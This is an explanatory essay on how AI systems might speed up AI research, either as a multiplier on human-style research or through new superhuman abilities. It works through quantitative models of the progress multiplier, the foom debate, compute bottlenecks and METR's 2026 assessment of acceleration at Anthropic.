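# Does AI progress depend on new superhuman abilities or on faster human research?

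## Two accounts of how AI could speed up AI research

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help develop the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and the better systems they help produce can do more of this work. Writers on AI call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that some people use it for any feedback from what models can do to how fast they improve, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that needs no humans.

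There is little doubt that AI contributes to its own progress, since most technologies play a part in their own improvement. The disagreement is about how. On the multiplier view, AI contributes mainly by speeding up the kind of research that humans already do, while on the new-ability view, it contributes mainly by doing things that no human team could do in any practical time. Someone can hold both views and take them to describe two parts of one process.

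### How a laboratory develops a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its development begins with ideas, such as a change in the network's design, cleaner training data or a better training procedure. Researchers and engineers turn an idea into code, try it on small models, and then drop it or test it at a larger scale. The company combines the changes that test well in a final training run, the long computation that produces the model it will release. Staff then evaluate the model by giving it test problems, comparing its answers with those of earlier models and checking for dangerous abilities.

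*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, describes most AI research as a grinding search for small gains, in which research and engineering often converge. In its hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 technical staff, 800 look for gains within current methods and 200 investigate new ones, but both groups spend much of their time writing code and running experiments. The split is only illustrative, but the size is realistic, since the essay puts the workforce of each leading laboratory in the single-digit thousands. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at these companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training a model.

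Much of the remaining money buys computing power, or compute. Companies use training compute to train their main model, experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models for customers, for evaluation, or for their own AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. Two much smaller Chinese companies also spent most of their R&D compute budgets on other work. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. The rest of the three companies'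 spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and models that were never released. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

Little is known outside the companies about how much inference compute goes into research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on its share of spending, though they quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI has also committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

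Models also improve through software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more capability out of the same compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Software progress is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by one simple measure, the training compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Other estimates they collect range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on the scale of the models and how much of the development process the estimate covers. Effective compute is physical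 compute multiplied by software efficiency. The two accounts differ mainly on software progress, which research staff, whether people or agents, produce directly.

Capability itself is harder to measure. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs. For frontier models, it has doubled every four to seven months, as Tadepalli notes. A capability index instead combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Both kinds of measure have flaws. A particularly relevant one here is that the time horizon can show AI systems taking on longer and longer human work but can't measure performance on tasks no human team could finish, because its scale is based on human completion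 times.

### One laboratory, two kinds of help

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new way of filtering training text improves a small model. Her laboratory has run hundreds of similar experiments. She needs a week to write the code, start the runs, fix the ones that fail and plot the results. An AI agent does it in a day. The result would not surprise her colleagues, but they have it six days sooner. Over thousands of experiments, such savings could raise the progress multiplier, which is the pace of AI progress with AI help divided by the pace without it. However, the agent shortens only the researcher's part of the work. The runs occupy the chips for as long as before, so the week shrinks to a day only if the runs are short.

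Suppose another system in the same laboratory proposes a new training method based on patterns across tens of thousands of old runs, patterns too faint for any person to have noticed. The laboratory tries the method, and the next model needs a tenth as much data. The staff can confirm that the method works and may come to understand why, but they would not have found it themselves on any budget and schedule the company could have offered. On the new-ability view, discoveries like this will account for most of AI's contribution to AI progress, even if they are rare.

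The essay on recursive self-improvement compares faster human research to a sports car that passes at 200 miles an hour and then at 300, a difference a bystander might barely notice. It compares new superhuman abilities to a car that has taught itself to fly. The essay leaves open which comparison fits the future, and attributes many disagreements about near-term AI and its regulation to differing intuitions on this question.

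### Good, Bostrom and the debate over "foom"

The idea of machines designing machines is much older than the present AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected humans to build the first ultraintelligent machine and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess.

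Good's argument is based on ability and hardly depends on speed. He accepted that machines were already faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but thought people were still more imaginative. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass them in imagination too. The weak point is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that it might not if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Whether acceleration can sustain itself is a separate question from whether machines can design machines.

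The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to that chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that splits into parallel parts. Adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, and need not be faster. Speed and collective superintelligence fit the multiplier view, since a laboratory can have fast agents or many of them, while quality superintelligence fits the new-ability view. The match is loose, because a large enough collective can produce things that no team a company could hire would produce.

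The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already debated much of this in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints their exchange, in which "foom" means very rapid self-improvement by an AI. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that privately uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computers to build better computer tools in 1962, and whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the right idea decades early and a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team's tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that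 the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought that such cases could not settle the matter, because the human brain stayed the same in all of them. Scientists build on earlier science, but they have the same brains as the first farmers. He argued that the brain contributes far more than any method people have devised for using it, since chimpanzees could not do experimental science even if they were told how. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would remove this fixed element. He expected self-improvement to achieve little until AI passed a threshold, and then to accelerate sharply. He granted that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points would be different, because they would speed up economic growth but leave the basic pattern intact. Hanson replied that his own forecast used long-tested social science about innovation,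 whereas Yudkowsky's relied on a new, untested theory.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson held exactly one of the two views. Yudkowsky also counted on machines that think millions of times faster than people, and the two disagreed partly about whether one small project could outpace the rest of the world. Hanson's picture of thousands of small insights fits well with AI research so far, in which laboratories work hard for small gains. But this is evidence about research by humans, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens when something else does the research.

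### Where to draw the line

A person with paper, pencil and unlimited time could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. Without a time limit, no AI could do anything that humans could not, and the new-ability view would be false by definition. The view therefore needs a time limit, and a large enough speed-up will bring tasks within that limit that used to take too long.

If the best recipe for training data lies somewhere among 100,000 experiments like the filtering experiment above, finding it would take one researcher more than 1,900 years at a week per experiment. A laboratory of 1,000 people would need about two years if everyone worked on it. Ten thousand agents, each taking a day per experiment, would need ten days if the laboratory had enough compute. The staff could do each step themselves, but in practice they would never have run enough experiments to find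 the recipe.

Copying raises the same difficulty more sharply. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a scenario from Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a nonprofit, in which AI matches a top human scientist and a company runs thousands or millions of copies. Davidson says that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations today. Each copy would do the kind of work human scientists do, but no company could hire an equivalent human workforce. A company also couldn't make up the difference by hiring less gifted people. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

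One system can also help in both ways. The agent that cuts a week's work to a day might, on the hundredth experiment, propose a method nobody had considered. That method might make agents cheaper to run, so the laboratory could run more of them. A laboratory that works faster will also reach a system with new abilities sooner.

The useful test is therefore whether more humans, or more time, could have produced the same result within a practical period, regardless of what kind of system produced it. "More humans" means people a company could actually recruit, including the best. A practical period is a few years at most, because a training method that arrives later may come after the models it would have improved have gone out of use. If the answer is yes, AI acted as a multiplier; otherwise, it showed a new ability. By this test, the one-day experiment is multiplication and the unforeseen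 training method is a new ability. A million copies of a top scientist could produce new-ability results through numbers alone. The search through 100,000 experiments is close to the boundary, because 1,000 people could conceivably work on it for two years but not for twenty.

The test concerns something that did not happen, so the evidence will usually be indirect: how many people had worked on the problem, for how long, and how close they had come to solving it. It is easier to show that humans could have solved the problem than that they couldn't, because it is enough for one human team to solve it independently.

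### What depends on the answer

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. On the multiplier view, it depends heavily on how many gains human-style research has left to find. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from efficiency gains of 400% a year, a figure it takes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ten times as many researchers might raise that to 4,000%, or only to 800% or 480% if human staff had already been finding most of the practical gains. On the new-ability view, AI could find gains that humans never could, so past human research is a poor guide to how many there are.

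AI could make human researchers more or less valuable. Someone with good research taste, which is skill at choosing the questions and experiments worth the time and compute, can get far more done with a large staff of agents, and so may be worth more to an employer. That advantage disappears if AI also becomes better at choosing, as would be true of the first ultraintelligent machine, which Good called the last invention that people need ever make.

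In a race between companies, how easily followers can catch up depends a lot on whether the leader makes many small improvements or a few large ones. In 2008, Hanson listed factors that affect how much competitors' products differ in quality, including reliance on a few crucial choices, which increases the differences, and information leaks, which reduce them. Followers can copy a steady flow of ordinary improvements, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. A training method that no human team could have found may be much harder to reconstruct from outside, although it too would spread if it leaked or if a rival built a system able to find it.

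## From time saved on tasks to a multiplier on progress

A claim that AI speeds up research can refer to several different quantities. At the same laboratory, an agent may write code 12 times faster than a researcher, the researcher may get twice as much done, and overall AI progress may be only a third faster. Some of the gain is lost at each step from the task to the researcher's output, to the laboratory's research, to its software progress, and to overall AI progress.

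### What a faster task does for a researcher

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the total speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half reading, planning and discussing results. If an agent makes the coding 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the coding takes 1 hour 40 minutes instead of 20 hours. The whole week's work then takes 21 hours 40 minutes, a speed-up of about 1.85, and even instant coding would only raise that to 2.

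Handing over a task still takes some of her time, because she has to write instructions, wait, and check the result. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, points out that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out. Converting time horizons into a research speed-up would require detailed records, such as screen recordings, of how people spend their time when working with AI.

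Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions. When code becomes quicker to produce, she may want more of it, for extra checks or extra variants of an experiment. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view rather than METR's, illustrates the extremes with left and right shoes, where more of one is nearly useless without the other, and with butter and margarine, which easily replace each other.

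Kwa's formula gives the multiplier on a researcher's output when AI makes coding g times faster and she divides her time as well as possible. The multiplier is [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)), where β is the share of her time that coding took up before AI and σ is the elasticity. With σ at zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and the 12-fold speed-up in coding again yields 1.85. With σ at 1, a standard middle case economists call Cobb-Douglas, the multiplier is the square root of 12, or about 3.5. With σ at 2, it is 6.5. We can therefore infer little about a researcher's output from a measured speed-up on a task unless we also know the elasticity.

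Kwa avoids much of this problem by starting from the amount of code instead of the speed of coding. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas estimate is the square root of 8, or 2.83. It changes by no more than about 3% for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. If code and other work were strong complements, researchers would have moved time from coding to other work, and only a speed-up of 23 times or more could explain eight times as much code. If the two were close substitutes, researchers would have moved time into coding, and a speed-up of four or five times would be enough. Total output is nearly the same in both cases. An elasticity of zero does not fit the figure, because code output could then at most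 double.

This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write longer code for the same function, and people may ask for things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long as a human's, and AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, his estimate falls to about 2, compared with his central estimate of 2.5.

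### Faster staff and more staff

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, also distinguishes serial from parallel labour acceleration. (Mythos is an Anthropic model.) A serial labour acceleration of 4 means that a company would be equally happy with AI or with employees who did everything four times faster without it, including meetings and thinking. A parallel labour acceleration of 4 means that it would be equally happy with AI or with four times as many employees of similar skill and knowledge without it. Many productivity claims are instead about how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This usually gives a higher number, since people did some of that work only because AI made it easy.

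Serial speed is worth more than extra researchers because research proceeds in steps. In the earlier example of filtering training text, the researcher needs to see the first result before she can choose a sensible second test. If she worked ten times faster, she could get through many more rounds in a month, as long as the runs were short. Ten people working at the old speed could run ten tests at once, but they would have to choose all ten before seeing any results.

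Good researchers who have seen the same results also tend to find the same idea most promising, so a second team either repeats the first team's work or settles for a weaker idea. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and usually model it by raising research effort to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers count as only ten times the effort. Copies of a single AI model could duplicate one another's work even more than people do, because they share tendencies and blind spots.

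Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, put rough numbers on both kinds of help. Their forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which a company's AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. They imagine that a company replaces every researcher with a digital copy who works 30 times faster. The company has no more chips than before, so each copy has only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of its own working time. When six AI safety researchers answered an informal poll, their median guess was that a tenth of the compute would cut their pace to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. (The formula in their footnote actually comes to about 26%, which would make the speed-up nearly 8.)

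They then add 30 times as many copies, and estimate that this multiplies progress by only another factor of 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6. The extra copies can plan experiments more carefully, monitor them as they run, and pursue theory that needs little compute. These estimates are guesses based on a tiny poll, but they show how 900 times as much labour might yield only about 20 times as much progress.

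### How AI 2027 defines and estimates its multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland's "AI R&D progress multiplier" covers software progress only. They compare two versions of the leading company, one that uses its newest AI systems to speed up research and one that is not allowed to. The second may still study AI models and use them to generate training data, but not to choose, design or run its experiments. Neither may expand its compute significantly. If the first makes as much software progress in one week as the second makes in five, the multiplier is 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland project human staff and compute from past trends, because otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing people. The multiplier accounts for limits on compute but not for easy ideas gradually running out, which they model separately.

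Their first estimate is for a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding part of AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. They suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster. If coding took half of research time, Amdahl's law would put the total speed-up just below 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate 5, because they expect the company to spend its cheap code on getting more out of its chips:

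| Source of the gain or loss | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Giving the most important project far more of the compute, since its team no longer leaves chips idle while it writes code | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Catching bugs, and stopping runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments that test several things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

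Together these come to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, which they round down to 5.

There is good reason to distrust this method. It gave a multiplier of 417 for the next milestone, an AI that matches the best human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this too high and chose 25 based on surveys. They also use interviews with five current or former employees of frontier companies. Asked directly how much faster AI progress would be if their company had 30 copies of each employee working 30 times faster, the five gave answers that average about 5, but their estimates for the separate sources of speed-up multiply to an average of about 14. One likely cause is that the sources overlap, since a company that catches a bug before a run starts doesn't need to stop that run early. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses an initial software speed-up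 of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8, for a system that fully automates AI research.

### Newman's objection and Greenblatt's reply

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected critics to cite Amdahl's law and argue that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never become more than ten times faster. They answer that AI can also choose better experiments. If each experiment were several times as informative, progress could more than double even if nobody ran experiments any faster.

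In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, software engineer Steve Newman objects that this answer treats progress as the product of two factors, when AI research consists of many different activities. People also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and better experiments will not make up for every delay in that work. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, which he expects AI to acquire late.

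In the comments, Newman gives an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but barely helps with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can speed up at most 100 times. AI 2027's multipliers go as high as 2,000. Newman grants that the example is oversimplified, but thinks research can't speed up that much if there is even a small gap in what AI can do.

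Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that AI 2027's later milestones rule out such gaps by definition. A system counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it can do the whole job of the best human researchers, including any part that would otherwise be a bottleneck, 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. Even if it were no better than people at the last 10 activities, it would still do them 30 times faster, which raises Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt would also expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster if the thousand best mathematicians were copied a billion times each and ran at 1,000 times human speed, even though mathematics also involves many kinds of task. On his view, a strong argument against large multipliers in AI research therefore has to be about compute, which mathematicians hardly need.

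Newman answered that speed doesn't help if quality is too low, since many fast agents that choose bad experiments might achieve very little. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen, but only before AI reaches the milestone, so it affects how long the milestone will take to reach. Newman accepted that much of his objection had come from reading the milestones too narrowly. Greenblatt also thinks AI 2027's multipliers are too high.

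Greenblatt's argument about full automation is stronger, but Newman's point holds as long as some necessary work still depends on people. Greenblatt guesses that the best employees of an AI company use compute about ten times as well as the median employee. He extrapolates from this gap to systems well beyond the best humans, and suggests that much better research taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute over 100 times more useful. Although this is expressed as a multiplier, it assumes new abilities, because neither more staff of the usual kind nor faster staff would achieve it.

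### Can research effort replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution matters again for the laboratory as a whole, where the two inputs are research labour, whether human or AI, and experiment compute. If the elasticity is 1 or more, enough labour can always make progress faster. Below 1, even unlimited labour can raise the pace only to a fixed maximum, because the chips set the limit. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, lists the maxima that follow from different values when the two inputs start with equal weight. He states them in terms of a related parameter, which converts to these elasticities:

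| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up of software progress, with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | No limit |

Estimates of the elasticity from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the maximum anywhere from 2 to 100. The difference between 0.83 and 0.91 would be hard to detect in any data on AI companies, but it changes the maximum by a factor of 32.

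In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland describe a laboratory with the same total compute as today's but fewer researchers and much less working time. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make far less progress should also expect a laboratory with many automated researchers to make far more. But this need not follow if labour and compute are complements. A company that already balances the two sensibly could lose a lot from having slower staff, because some of its chips would have no useful work, yet gain little from having faster staff, because they would not have enough chips.

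Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' past choices of staff and compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For each observation, they collected or estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace staff with compute should buy much more compute per employee. The size of this response gives the elasticity.

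Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's basic calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They also run the calculation with experiments in place of raw compute, assuming that researchers need to test ideas at close to the scale of the newest models, so each useful experiment grows as the models grow. On that assumption, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept shifting their spending from staff to compute, and the estimate drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

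Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which calculation is right. The first uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first calculation described research correctly. The first result is also less stable. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, just on the side of complements, while the second result stays near or below zero in every check.

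However, the second calculation also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's estimate of 9.6% for OpenAI's final training runs suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but the data can't show that it did.

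The disagreement between the two calculations is about how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. Whitfill and Wu assume this accuracy stays fixed. If AI became much better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, each chip would support more useful experiments, and compute would limit progress less. Agents that worked faster but predicted no better than people would not have this effect.

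Redwood Research takes a middle position and treats labour and compute as roughly Cobb-Douglas. Its formula makes the pace of AI research proportional to serial labour speed to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. Kwa, who attributes the formula to Greenblatt, applies it to his estimate of a 2.83-fold increase in a researcher's output and gets a 1.77-fold research speed-up. Redwood Research considers labour exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible, which would put the speed-up between about 1.4 and 2.1. If the elasticity is close to zero, the gain could almost disappear.

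### From software progress to overall progress

Doubling a laboratory's software progress does not double AI progress, because models also improve when companies train them with more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to separate the two contributions. They estimated how much the time horizon grows with training compute alone, using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. Time horizons across the industry have grown faster than this relationship predicts. Whitfill et al. attribute the rest of the growth to better algorithms, which they estimate multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year.

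They also cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 3.5 times from algorithms and about 4.5 times from compute means algorithms contributed roughly 46% of the total. They do not state this percentage, and it is very uncertain. The 95% interval for their estimate of algorithmic progress allows a share of about 31% to 71%.

Suppose that 46% of AI progress comes from software and 54% from training compute, and that AI speeds up only the software part. Doubling software progress then raises the overall pace to 0.54 + 2 × 0.46, or 1.46 times what it was. Doubling the overall pace takes a software multiplier of about 3.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead attribute about half of current progress to training compute, and Redwood Research attributes a third to it. The last column below shows how much faster staff would have to become,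 calculated with Redwood Research's formula.

| Software's share of progress | Overall pace if software progress doubles | Software multiplier needed to double the overall pace | Staff speed-up needed to double the overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (derived from Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.46 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| 50% (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | 1.50 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 67% (Redwood Research) | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

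On the 46% split, Kwa's research speed-up of 1.77 becomes an overall speed-up of about 1.35, so an eightfold increase in code makes AI progress about a third faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe chains of this kind by giving each link an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the one before, and multiplying the elasticities. With the numbers used here, the elasticities are 0.5, 0.55 and 0.46, so at the start 1% more code makes overall progress only about 0.13% faster.

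The split describes past growth, and it could mislead if software progress depends on growing compute. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so extra research labour would not speed it up. In that model, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons. When they include human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth still reduces time horizon growth by about 45%.

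Training compute also limits the total differently from the slow tasks in Amdahl's law. A researcher must finish the slow tasks before the work is done, whereas better software and more compute each add to a model's capability separately. If software accounts for 46% of progress, a software multiplier of 25 would raise the overall pace about 12-fold, even if training compute grew no faster than before.

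## What has been measured inside AI companies

Estimating the progress multiplier from the speedup on a task requires assumptions about elasticities, compute and the share of progress that comes from software. The alternative is to measure how fast a company's models improve and check whether the pace changed once agents took on part of the work. Outsiders rarely have the data for this, because companies keep their newest models and internal records secret. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR considerable access to both.

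### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published the findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

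*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces METR's list of the information it had access to. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, staff numbers, lines of code and spending on agents, and surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them. It also includes past measurements of algorithmic efficiency and records of which people were credited with particular advances. About 15 employees gave interviews, but the most sensitive topics were off limits. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR.

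In the central measurement, METR used Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to METR, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, this meant the models gained about as much on benchmarks in one year as they had in the two years between October 2023 and October 2025.

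The interval understates the uncertainty because it is based on only one way of doing the calculation. METR got values ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analyzed the data in other ways.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for its model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
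| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A system card is the document in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR's includes newer models. These are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A few high scores at the end of a one-year trend line can make it much steeper. thezvi thinks that someone looking only at released models could still have argued that the pace changed just once, with a jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

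The drop to 1.4 with other developers' models included is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make 1.9 too high. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores less reliable than Anthropic's. A 40% gain and a 90% gain would lead to quite different forecasts.

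METR's overall judgement of a speed-up of about 2 times applies to "well-specified tasks" and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project share this judgement. Thezvi notes that the team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

The index also has a bias that no choice of analysis removes. As Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on these may be faster than progress on "messy" work. Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. In the other direction, METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's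 *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Readers can check little of this themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Thezvi infers from this that the full case is stronger than the public one. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore has METR's statement that it believes the conclusion, and the AECI result, which partly supports that conclusion.

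### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so only faster growth could have made the line steeper. That leaves software progress, which would have to be 2.5 to 3.2 times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses how uncertain this is. Rodriguez gives part of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but these would not explain why it has lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the rest of the argument.

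Recent history gives some reason to doubt the argument from persistence. Epoch AI found, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In those years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people used chatbots to write snippets of code, which they copied into text editors. So the industry's pace nearly doubled when AI could give researchers only modest help, and it stayed there for more than two years. Something similar could have happened at Anthropic in late 2025. METR saw internal evidence on this point, but the public cannot tell how much of the 80% depends on it.

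Even if the 80% is right, the progress multiplier is less than 2, because Anthropic would have sped up somewhat without AI. If the earlier pace was 1, the present pace is 2, and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without AI, so the multiplier is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. If the present pace is instead 1.3 or 3, the same share gives a multiplier of 1.2 or 2.1. The true figure is probably a little higher in each case, since AI already helped somewhat in the earlier period. Kwa used the amount of code Anthropic merged to estimate an overall speed-up of about 1.35, but counted only help with coding, and only up to the second quarter of 2026.

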